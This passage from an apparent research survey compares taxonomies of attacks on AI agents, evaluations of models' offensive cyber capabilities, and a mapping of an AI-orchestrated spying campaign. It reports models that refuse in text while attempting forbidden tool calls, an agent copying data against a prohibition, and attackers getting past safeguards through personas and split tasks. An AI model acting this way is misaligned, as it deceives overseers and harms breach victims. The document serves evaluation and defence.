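|---|---|---|
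| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent treats untrusted content as instructions | 57 |
| Tool and action-layer attacks | Someone manipulates a tool's description or interface | 70 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | Someone corrupts stored information that the agent later recalls | 34 |
| Multi-agent attacks | Harmful influence passes between agents | 18 |
| Backdoors | A trigger activates planted behaviour | 19 |
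| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | Someone exploits the agent's ability to operate a computer or run code | 24 |
| Skills and supply-chain attacks | Someone compromises a reusable component | 51 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | Someone alters the agent's goals or plan | 11 |

The component under attack, the capability abused, the attacker's objective and the impact are separate dimensions. If a thief gets the library's data through an instruction hidden in a document, the attack belongs in the first class, but if the thief gets it by altering the upload tool's description, the attack belongs in the second. The impact is the same, but the library would have to repair different things.

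The rule about decisive cause settles some disputes between coders. In one case, a planted backdoor took effect while an agent was using a tool. One coder chose the tool class and the other chose the backdoor class. The final label was "backdoor" because the tool was only where the effect appeared.

Before such disputes were settled, the two coders chose the same class for 79% of the 159 attacks they could compare, which is fairly good agreement for eight classes. They agreed less about what counted as one attack. Of the 367 records that at least one coder identified, both identified only 164. The counts in the table therefore depend on what is treated as one attack. They also reflect what researchers have written about, so they don't show which attacks are most common.

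The other review, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, the surface where the attack enters and the path it follows. The seven goals are data theft, subverting the agent's rules or decisions, gaining privileges, wasting resources, fraud, keeping a lasting foothold and compromising the supply chain. The surfaces include prompts, retrieved documents, tools, cloud services, memory and other agents. The five paths run from a malicious prompt to a tool, from outside content through the model to a tool, from one tool to another, from a poisoned document index to a response, and from agent to agent. For an instruction hidden in the library's settings file, the goal would be data theft, the surface would be content, and the attack would follow the second path.

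This scheme describes how an attack unfolds better than a single class can, but its dimensions overlap. For example, supply-chain compromise is both a goal and a surface. Several goals are usually means to another goal, so the review also divides the goals into "enablers" and "outcomes".

Both taxonomies treat the agent as a victim that an attacker corrupts, or as an instrument that the attacker then uses against someone else. Neither has a category that properly fits the agent that copied the library's records as a precaution. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors and define a cause as something the attacker controls. Their class for goal manipulation seems closest, but it requires a manipulator. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five kinds of adversary, none of which is the agent itself: outsiders, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders and compromised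 services.

Their review does include a measure that works without an attacker, the "out-of-role action rate", which is the number of actions an agent's role does not allow divided by all the actions it takes. If the upload were the only one of the library agent's six actions outside its role, the rate would be 1/6, or about 17%. A high rate could come from drift, a badly specified role or an attack, so the measure detects a breach without identifying its cause.

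A case in which a criminal's own agent follows instructions is also hard to classify, because nobody has compromised the agent. These gaps are reasonable in catalogues of attacks on agents, but an analyst who used the catalogues to sort incidents would have to invent an attacker or leave such cases out.

Other schemes show that the gap is easy to narrow. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines five ways that risk can enter with seven kinds of impact. One of the five is "intrinsic failures", which need no attacker. Wang and colleagues divide such failures further by asking a fixed series of questions, starting with whether the user authorised the action. The precautionary copy fails at that first question. However, *AgentCanary* attributes intrinsic failures to an agent's limitations in ambiguous, underspecified or high-stakes tasks, which poorly describes an agent that understands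 a clear prohibition and works around it.

### Refusing in text and refusing in action

Judging an agent by its written reply alone assumes that an agent that refuses a request hasn't carried it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this assumption on six leading models of the time. They gave each model simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, most of them using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules), and two legitimate ones. They varied the wording, the standing instructions and the monitoring of tool calls, and ran each combination three times, which gave 17,420 usable results.

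The GAP benchmark scores words and actions separately. A run is safe in text if the final reply refuses and reveals none of the personal data planted in the test. It is safe in its tool calls if the model attempts no forbidden call, whether or not a control would have blocked it. The name GAP refers to runs that are safe in text but not in their tool calls.

All six models had runs in which they refused in text but still attempted a forbidden call. There were 219 such runs even when standing instructions stressed safety. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 under instructions that encouraged tool use, where 211 of its 266 text refusals (79.3%) accompanied a forbidden call. Under those instructions, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 84% of all harmful scenarios, so an observer could infer almost nothing from a text refusal about what it had done. Text refusals were more informative for Claude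 Sonnet 4.5, which under the same instructions attempted a forbidden call 26% of the time overall and 7.2% of the time when it refused in text.

The models' overall safety is harder to compare. Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the others in 21% to 33%, but Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted such calls.

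The benchmark shares some problems with other action labels. In most fields, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, and 3.8% of legitimate runs also triggered the scoring rules. A model may have looked at the data and then decided to refuse, which would be less serious than sending it to someone while claiming to refuse. The scoring also treats each call separately, so it would miss a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls.

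*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open-weight models that refused a request in an ordinary chat would also refuse it when they had tools. Each request had matched versions with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools. Those versions also named the tools, so the wording may account for part of the difference.

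They then looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model stopped calling tools and seldom because it made a safer call.

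## Classifying by stage of attack

Security analysts usually group an attacker's actions by stage of attack. Scanning a network, stealing a password and copying a database belong to different stages, and an attacker often needs the results of one stage to begin the next. Labeling an agent's tool calls by stage records some of their purpose, which the calls alone don't show, and lets testers examine which parts of an attack the agent can already carry out. The two standard schemes, the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK, both predate AI agents.

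### The Cyber Kill Chain

The American defence company Lockheed Martin created the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into seven stages. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used it as the starting point for testing AI models. Suppose a gang wants a museum's list of donors:

1. **Reconnaissance**: the gang finds out who handles the museum's invoices.
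2. **Weaponization**: it prepares a document that carries malicious software.
3. **Delivery**: it emails the document to a clerk.
4. **Exploitation**: the clerk opens the document, and the software uses a flaw to start running.
5. **Installation**: the software embeds itself so that it survives a restart.
6. **Command and control**: the software contacts the gang, which can now send it orders.
7. **Actions on objectives**: the gang copies the list.

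A defender who blocks one stage may stop the whole attack, so the chain helps an organisation decide where to put its defences. But the chain is coarse, because an attacker who already has a staff password can skip most of it. The agent that stole from the library in the earlier example had such a password, and all six of its tool calls would probably count as one stage, actions on objectives.

### Tactics, techniques and mappings

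ATT&CK divides attacks more finely. Its publisher, the American non-profit MITRE (2026), describes it as "grounded in real-world observations" and as a common language for defenders. It has three levels:

- A **tactic** is an aim. MITRE words tactics as things an attacker is trying to do. In its related catalogue for AI systems, for example, the entry for the tactic Persistence begins "The adversary is trying to maintain their foothold".
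- A **technique** is a way of achieving the aim. Phishing is a technique for the tactic Initial Access.
- A **sub-technique** is a specific variant, such as phishing with an attachment.

The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ordinary company systems, with separate sets for mobile devices and industrial control systems. MITRE lays them out as a matrix with one column per tactic. The columns run roughly in the order of an attack, but Rees warns in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* against treating them as a timeline, because attackers skip columns and go back to earlier ones.

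Some techniques appear in several columns. Using a genuine user's account is listed under Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Stealth, because an attacker might log in to enter a network, stay there, gain more power or look like a member of staff. An analyst can identify the technique from the log but has to infer the aim.

A mapping is a list of the techniques used in one attack, with a note on each. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* covers the 2025 spying campaign to which Anthropic gave its maximum risk score. Five of the entries, with their tactics added, look like this:

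| Tactic | Technique | Sub-technique | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Active Scanning | Vulnerability Scanning | The agent looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems |
| Resource Development | Obtain Capabilities | Artificial Intelligence | The attackers got access to Claude Code |
| Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials | Credentials In Files | The agent took login certificates from stored files |
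| Collection | Automated Collection | None | The agent gathered and processed data without human direction |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service | None | The agent summarised the data, and the attackers approved its removal |

Two organisations can map the same attack differently, so small differences in the number of techniques mean very little. MITRE has 26 entries for this campaign, while Anthropic counted 30 techniques. MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement (moving from one machine to others inside a network), but none of its 26 entries is a lateral-movement technique. Anthropic names two such techniques. The most likely reason is that MITRE worked from Anthropic's published account and Anthropic had its own records. MITRE's total also falls to 22 if sub-techniques of the same technique count once.

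The tactics also change. Version 19 of ATT&CK split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19* (in Italian) explains that the old tactic had come to hold more than 40 techniques with no common aim. Some disguise malicious code and leave the security tools running, while others switch the tools off, which gives defenders a different problem. The split brings the catalogue closer to its own definition of a tactic, but analysts have to relabel older data before comparing it with new data.

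### Choosing tests by the cost of each stage

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted test results that defenders could act on. A hospital can't use a high score on one hacking skill to decide where to spend its security budget. They argued that the main danger from AI is that it lowers the cost of attacks. Some stages of an attack used to need months of expert work, so only well-funded groups could carry out complex attacks. AI could make those stages cheap.

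Their method has four steps: collect typical attack chains, find the costly stages, build tests for those stages, and use the results to estimate how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs.

For the first step, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. These included use of Google's own Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The team combined them with records of past breaches and chose seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

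- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which inserts commands into a website's database queries
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the defenders don't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages that other people visit

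The seven attack categories overlap, since phishing is a way to gain access, malware is a tool and "zero-day" describes a flaw. The team listed a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing, although ransomware also belongs to its malware category. The overlap matters little for choosing tests, but it would make the categories poor labels for incidents.

In the second step, the team looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest or most expensive for an attacker. It studied breach records and asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts to assess thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The team converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted any stage that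 made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

An attacker can save no more at any stage than that stage's share of the total cost. If AI made weaponization free in an attack with these average proportions, 64% of the cost would remain, so the same budget would pay for 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many attacks. Free installation would increase the number of attacks only about 1.03 times. Defenders therefore learn more about costs from a test of weaponization than from a test of installation.

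The estimates are rough. For six of the thirteen attacks, one expert made the estimate and a second only commented on it. The average cost of the "actions on objectives" stage was $525,000 with the SolarWinds spying operation included and $16,500 without it. The estimates are also for human attackers. An agent may be fast at tasks that are slow for people, or the reverse, so the stage that holds up an AI-run attack could be one the experts considered cheap.

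For the third step, the team used 50 challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The challenges were unpublished, so the model was unlikely to have trained on them. Some required finding and exploiting a flaw within a narrow setting, some required avoiding detection, and others required reaching a broader goal in a simulated network. The model had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn.

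The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% for operational security (staying undetected and untraced), 30% for malware development, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. Nobody could now infer the same about the best agents, given the Astra models' results on AISI's hardened range.

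The framework has remained more useful than the score. It showed that evaluators had concentrated on testing whether models could exploit vulnerabilities and had neglected evasion and keeping access, where this model did comparatively well. But the fourth step was still incomplete, because the team proposed measures such as the time a model takes compared with a human, then reported its test results as solve rates. A defender can't tell from a solve rate how many days of work the model would save an attacker.

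A table of separate stages also leaves out the work of connecting them. Someone has to read the reconnaissance results, decide which machine to try, and change the plan when an attempt fails. The simulated networks tested some of this work, but the cost estimates don't list it separately. An agent that connects the stages well could make an attack much cheaper without being exceptional at any one of them.

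### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Anthropic's researchers found this kind of coordination in a real attack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to map, summarised what each did, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics.

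The 13,873 observations across 832 accounts average about 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. An "observation" therefore seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once. An attacker who scanned one machine would be counted the same way as one whose agent scanned thousands.

Most accounts used AI to prepare attacks. For example, 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Defense Evasion was the most common tactic, used by 84% of accounts, but MITRE had split it in two by the time the study appeared. About 65% of accounts used AI to disguise files or code, which now belongs under Stealth, and about 55% used it to disable or weaken security tools, which now belongs under Defense Impairment.

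Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- **Threat** (up to 35 points) covers how clear the person's harmful intent was, their technical skill, intelligence about them and their attempts to avoid detection. Claude graded skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability** (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm, and the risk of the interface. Agentic coding tools and programmatic access earn the most interface points because they can automate actions.
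- **Impact** (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences attributable to the AI's part in the operation.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose to add them so that the score would still flag cases where one factor is missing. Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent gets working malware from the model, but there is no sign of a victim. An investigator would want to see that case. With 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, its sum is 60, while its product is 0. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how much concern a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

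The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Use of AI for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and for automated data theft by 6.2%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit Anthropic's interpretation that attackers were moving from preparation to live operations, but most use remained in the early stages. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. Better detection could also have changed which accounts entered the sample.

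Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method probably accounts for some of this difference, since an attacker moving through a network already has a victim and is likely to earn points for impact. Some other markers rest on very few cases. For example, techniques for using remote services were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts, but fewer than 12 accounts used AI for them.

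Two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker, skill and the number of techniques used, correlated only weakly with risk. The correlation was 0.28 for skill, after the researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid counting it twice, and 0.27 for the number of techniques. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line relationship with skill accounts for about 8% of the variation, and one with the number of techniques about 7%. Skill and the number of techniques were not closely related to each other either. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026).

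These correlations apply to people Anthropic had already banned for cyber misuse. Correlations tend to be weaker in such a group because it excludes the harmless cases. Among all of Claude's users, someone who asked for help with 16 attack techniques would stand out.

### Thirty techniques against sixteen

The attacker behind the 2025 spying campaign scored 100 and used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median of 16, across 13 of the 14 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Ranking accounts by number of techniques would therefore have put those low-risk accounts above the most dangerous account in the sample.

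For example, someone who spends months asking a model for samples of 31 kinds of attack code, and never uses any of them, would have a longer list of techniques than someone whose agent applies 30 techniques to a live network and chooses each step based on the results of the last.

Guru and colleagues concluded that the important difference was orchestration, the use of an agent to link many stages into one operation. The agent carried out commands, interpreted the results and adapted to unexpected systems, while people still made the strategic decisions. All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no entry for agent-run attacks or for choosing targets autonomously. The researchers proposed new categories that would span the existing tactics.

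The perfect match between the observations and ATT&CK may overstate how complete the catalogue is. The researchers extracted techniques from summaries in order to map them to ATT&CK, so they may never have recorded behaviour that had no matching technique. They saw the gap only when they compared the mapping with what they knew about the campaign.

A defender of ATT&CK could fairly reply that MITRE built it to describe behaviour, and that a count of entries shouldn't be expected to rank danger. Threat analysts often treat using many techniques as a sign of sophistication. The 30-against-16 comparison discredits that habit, which would be unreliable even with a perfect catalogue. Adding an entry for orchestration would raise the spying campaign's count from 30 to 31 and leave the ranking almost unchanged.

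The reply doesn't answer the other complaint, that omitting who chose the next step leaves out something important about the campaign. MITRE's mapping partly includes this. Its note on Automated Collection, shown in the table above, records that the agent worked without human direction. But because this is in a free-text note, an analyst can't search for every campaign with the same feature as easily as for every campaign that used phishing.

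ATT&CK has no entry for a human attacker's decision to move from one machine to another either, because it records only what attackers do. Orchestration would fit awkwardly as another technique because it serves every tactic and the victim may see only the resulting actions. Anthropic could read the prompts, but a victim might have to guess from the attack's speed whether an AI was directing it. A separate field recording who or what chose each step, with "unknown" as an option, seems better than a new technique and is close to what Guru and colleagues proposed.

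The risk score is weaker evidence for their explanation. A total of 100 requires full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact. A custom-built scaffold probably earned the spies some points for skill, but no part of the score directly measures how well an attacker links stages. The spies' clear intent and government victims would have raised the total whatever the agent's role. Guru and colleagues didn't report a measure of orchestration for the other 831 accounts. Their explanation is plausible and rests on detailed knowledge of one campaign, but they haven't tested whether orchestration predicts risk in general.

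The score also gives extra points for agentic interfaces, which might seem to favour the researchers' conclusion. This is a smaller problem here because 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so those points can't explain why one account stood out. The researchers found no statistically detectable difference in risk between people who used chat, programmatic access or coding tools, so either the interface points are few or people who used chat made up for them elsewhere in the score.

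The sample is a more serious limitation. It includes only people who used one company's models, were caught by that company, and about whom it had enough information. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware can't appear in it, and a careful one who hides the purpose of each request may not either. The mapping also covers only what people used AI for, so an account with no lateral movement may belong to someone who did that part without AI. The 6.5% figure therefore describes only these accounts and is not a sound estimate of how many attackers use AI inside networks.

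### What MITRE has added

MITRE had begun adding AI to ATT&CK before Anthropic's study appeared. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* includes two relevant techniques from version 19, which MITRE released in April 2026. One covers attackers who query public AI services to research their targets. The other covers making text, audio, images or video for an attack, with or without AI. Neither technique covers an agent that runs the attack.

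Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026, four months after the study. According to MITRE, it added techniques that target or use AI, and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new techniques, both under the tactic Execution. In direct injection, the attacker gives the instructions to the system as input, while in indirect injection the instructions are hidden.

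These entries help with some cases that older versions handled badly. For example, if a hidden instruction makes a company's agent send out a customer list, an analyst can now record how the attacker gained control of the agent. But the number of tactics remained at 15, and MITRE's summary of the release mentions no cross-cutting category for orchestration. An attack that an agent carries out without instructions is even harder to record, because ATT&CK describes what adversaries do and there may be no adversary in that case.

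The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, describes MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, as covering tactics and techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems". Some ATLAS tactics correspond to those in ATT&CK. For example, ATLAS's reconnaissance tactic links to the ATT&CK tactic of the same name, but includes finding out what AI a victim uses. Cunningham (2026), who manages research at the centre, reported that a recent project had expanded ATLAS's threat content and sped up its reporting of new attacks.

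ATLAS has also expanded to cover agents. Zenity, a security company that contributed to its first update of 2026, described new attack paths at the "orchestration and execution layers". Zenity was referring to attacks on the software that coordinates a victim's agents, whereas Guru and colleagues used "orchestration" to mean an attacker's use of an agent to coordinate an intrusion.

The attackers in the spying campaign got past Claude's safeguards by inventing personas and splitting their work into innocent-looking tasks. ATLAS covers this kind of manipulation of a model, while ATT&CK covers the break-ins that followed. Even together, the two catalogues have no standard label for the agent's choice of its next step. Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic was discussing this gap with MITRE and, in the meantime, developing its own signals for detecting agents that carry out many steps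 unaided.

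## Classifying by skill tested

Some evaluators sort their tests by skill because an agent needs certain skills at almost every stage of an attack. An agent that is bad at staying hidden, for example, may fail at several stages for that reason, and a list of failed stages won't make this obvious.

A detailed example is *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, which the evaluation firm Irregular updated in April 2025. It divides the subject into capabilities, domains and "strengths".

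### Capabilities, domains and strengths

A capability, which Irregular also calls a skill, is the ability to apply security knowledge to reach a goal. Irregular lists five:

- **Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance**: learning about a target from public sources, or about its network from the inside.
- **Tool and malware development**: writing software for attacks and setting up the infrastructure it needs.
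- **Execution and tool usage**: choosing and using existing hacking tools, or making do with the ordinary software and stored passwords on the target's machines.
- **Operational security**: avoiding detection and, after discovery, leaving little evidence and hiding who was responsible.
- **Infection vectors**: finding a way in, either through flaws in software or by deceiving people.

A domain is the setting in which an attacker applies a capability. Irregular's four examples are industrial systems, mobile devices, long-running operations against a network, and supply-chain operations.

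Irregular uses reconnaissance to explain why the two must be kept apart. An attacker planning a break-in and an attacker already inside a network both need to learn about their target, but they do very different work. The gang that wanted the museum's donor list started by finding out who handles the invoices, which might only require looking at the museum's website. Once inside, the gang would have to work out from stored files and network traffic which machine holds the list. An agent could be good at the first job and bad at the second, so a reconnaissance score from one setting is weak evidence of its ability in the other.

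Confusing the two can also lead testers to misread a failure. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, failed to complete AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, where it got stuck among ordinary office computers. A newer version of the model completed the range. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a stronger result from the consultancy Booz Allen, whose agents met every objective in eight industrial scenarios. They needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to its industrial controls. Booz Allen ran the test in its own lab, so the result depends heavily on how realistic that lab was.

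Irregular acknowledges that the domains overlap. For example, spies who enter a telephone company's network through a tampered software update and stay for a year have carried out both a supply-chain operation and a long-running network operation. Two of the four domains describe the target and the other two describe the kind of operation, so testers would do better to record the target and the kind of operation separately.

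Strengths are skills, knowledge or access that would let an attacker launch far more attacks, or reach targets that are otherwise too well protected. Irregular's examples include breaking common encryption, planting a weakness in a widely used security standard, and obtaining a major software company's internal documents. A test of an agent's skill can't detect the last one, because it depends on what the attacker already has. But a tester could give an agent such documents and measure how much they help.

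### What the tests sample

The Frontier Model Forum lists six skills that developers currently test: reconnaissance, social engineering (deceiving people), malicious code generation, vulnerability discovery and exploitation, tool usage, and network operations. The Forum calls these "domains", although most are what Irregular would call capabilities.

The lists differ in two important ways. The Forum separates deceiving people from exploiting software, while Irregular puts both under infection vectors. The Forum's division is better for testing, since a model that writes persuasive emails may be poor at finding flaws in code. But the Forum treats staying hidden as part of network operations, along with moving between machines and gaining privileges, rather than listing operational security separately. A tester who gives a single score for network operations could therefore rate an agent highly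 even if it set off every alarm on the way to its target.

The table shows roughly which skills the common test formats sample. "Benchmarks" here means automatically scored sets of questions or small tasks.

| Skill | Capture-the-flag tasks | Cyber ranges | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using tools | Yes | Yes | In task-based sets |
| Writing malicious code | Little | Sometimes | Yes |
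| Reconnaissance | Little, since the task supplies a target | Mostly inside the network | Mostly as knowledge |
| Staying hidden | In a few specialised sets | Only if the range has defences | In a few |
| Deceiving people | No | Only with simulated people | In phishing simulations |
| Planning a long attack | Little | Yes | In a few |

Researching a target from outside, deceiving people and covering tracks are the least tested skills. AISI's early ranges start with the agent already inside the network, so it does not need to study the staff or trick anyone. Testing whether an agent can cover its tracks takes extra work because someone must investigate after the attack.

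In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among AISI's reasons for moving from public capture-the-flag tasks to custom ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases on undefended ranges, depending on the range and model, and in 0% to 55% once the researchers added AI defenders. The strongest attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, so these figures don't show how the Astra models would do against the same defenders.

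Newer tests fill some of the gaps. *PACEbench* includes chained flaws and defended targets, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents could alter their attack code to get past a machine's defences. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* extends testing to more domains, using real mobile devices, hosted services and databases with their normal protections in place. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is a set of multi-stage attacks in which agents can try to deceive simulated employees, who vary in how alert they are to security.

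Separate scores for each skill can reveal a weakness that an overall score would hide. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on single-skill challenges. Average success rose from 94% to 100% for network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evasion. An equally weighted average would have risen from about 77% to 84%, and a reader could have assumed that evasion had improved too.

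### Whether planning is a hacking skill

Irregular's 2025 taxonomy leaves out planning and orchestration (dividing an attack into steps, tracking them and changing course when one fails) because people need these skills for many things besides hacking. Irregular accepted that weak planning often holds AI systems back, and it monitored planning in its own tests. It also excluded general programming, partly because it saw no clear place to stop, since someone could argue that hacking also requires good English.

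Some evidence suggests that general ability drives hacking ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measured length by how long a human expert would need. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The similar rates could come from a shared improvement in planning, but developers might also have trained their models heavily on both kinds of task.

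But an attack's success can depend on skills that are not unique to attacks, such as planning. A developer who used the 2025 taxonomy to check that its tests covered the threats would find no gap even if it had never tested planning. Leaving out such skills is reasonable when measuring what is specific to hacking, but much less so when estimating danger.

Irregular has since made planning central in *CyScenarioBench*, which describes orchestration as the "distinguishing competency" that separates operational ability from technical proficiency. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes.

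Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a method for scoring the difficulty of attack scenarios, lists six capabilities: planning, vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security and social engineering. The list no longer includes malware development, because Irregular now regards it as a mixture of software engineering, evasion and exploitation. That is reasonable for scoring difficulty, but a list of how people misuse AI should include malware development, since most of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study were used for it.

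The scoring method gives an idea of how much Irregular thinks planning matters. The test's designers divide a scenario into *n* steps and give each a difficulty score, *s*, based on how hard it would be for a human. They also give the whole scenario a planning score, *P*, from 0 to 10. The total is:

SOLVE+ = P/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The exponentials make the hardest steps count most, and subtracting n − 1 ensures that a step with a difficulty of 0 adds nothing. Irregular tried the method on a ten-step exercise modelled on a Russian espionage group. The exercise's planning score of 4.2 contributed 4.2/5 = 0.84 points to a total of 5.4. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding 0.84 points multiplies the combined difficulty of the steps by e^0.84, or about 2.3. Planning can add at most two points, which multiplies the difficulty by about 7.4.

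Irregular calls this weight its current best estimate. The weight also describes difficulty for people, and an agent may find planning easier or harder than a person does. Even experienced testers find it hard to predict what will stop an agent. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did.

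### Results from the UK ranges

AISI's ranges test planning by making each part of an attack depend on earlier parts. AISI initially tested seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, where it placed vulnerabilities along a sequence that leads to the goal. The Last Ones has 32 steps across four network sections and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

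The table sets their main results beside those for the hardened range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
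| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one interrupted run.

The Zero Energy network has separate areas for ordinary business, management and research. AISI told agents to gain administrative control of the research area and gave them no further guidance. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the systems worked, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

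The test conditions limit which skills the perfect scores cover. Because of the set-up error, the agents could skip the outward-facing machines and reach protected internal systems directly. Mathur reports that they still had no login credentials and that AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no real users to deceive, no security team responding to attacks, and no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. The scores therefore cover research and movement through an internal network, but provide little evidence of whether the agents can deceive people or evade an active security team.

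### Separating planning from technical skill

Results on cyber ranges suggest that planning should be its own category, but completing a range also requires technical skill, so the two are hard to separate. The best comparison would be between models that have equal technical skill but get different results on ranges.

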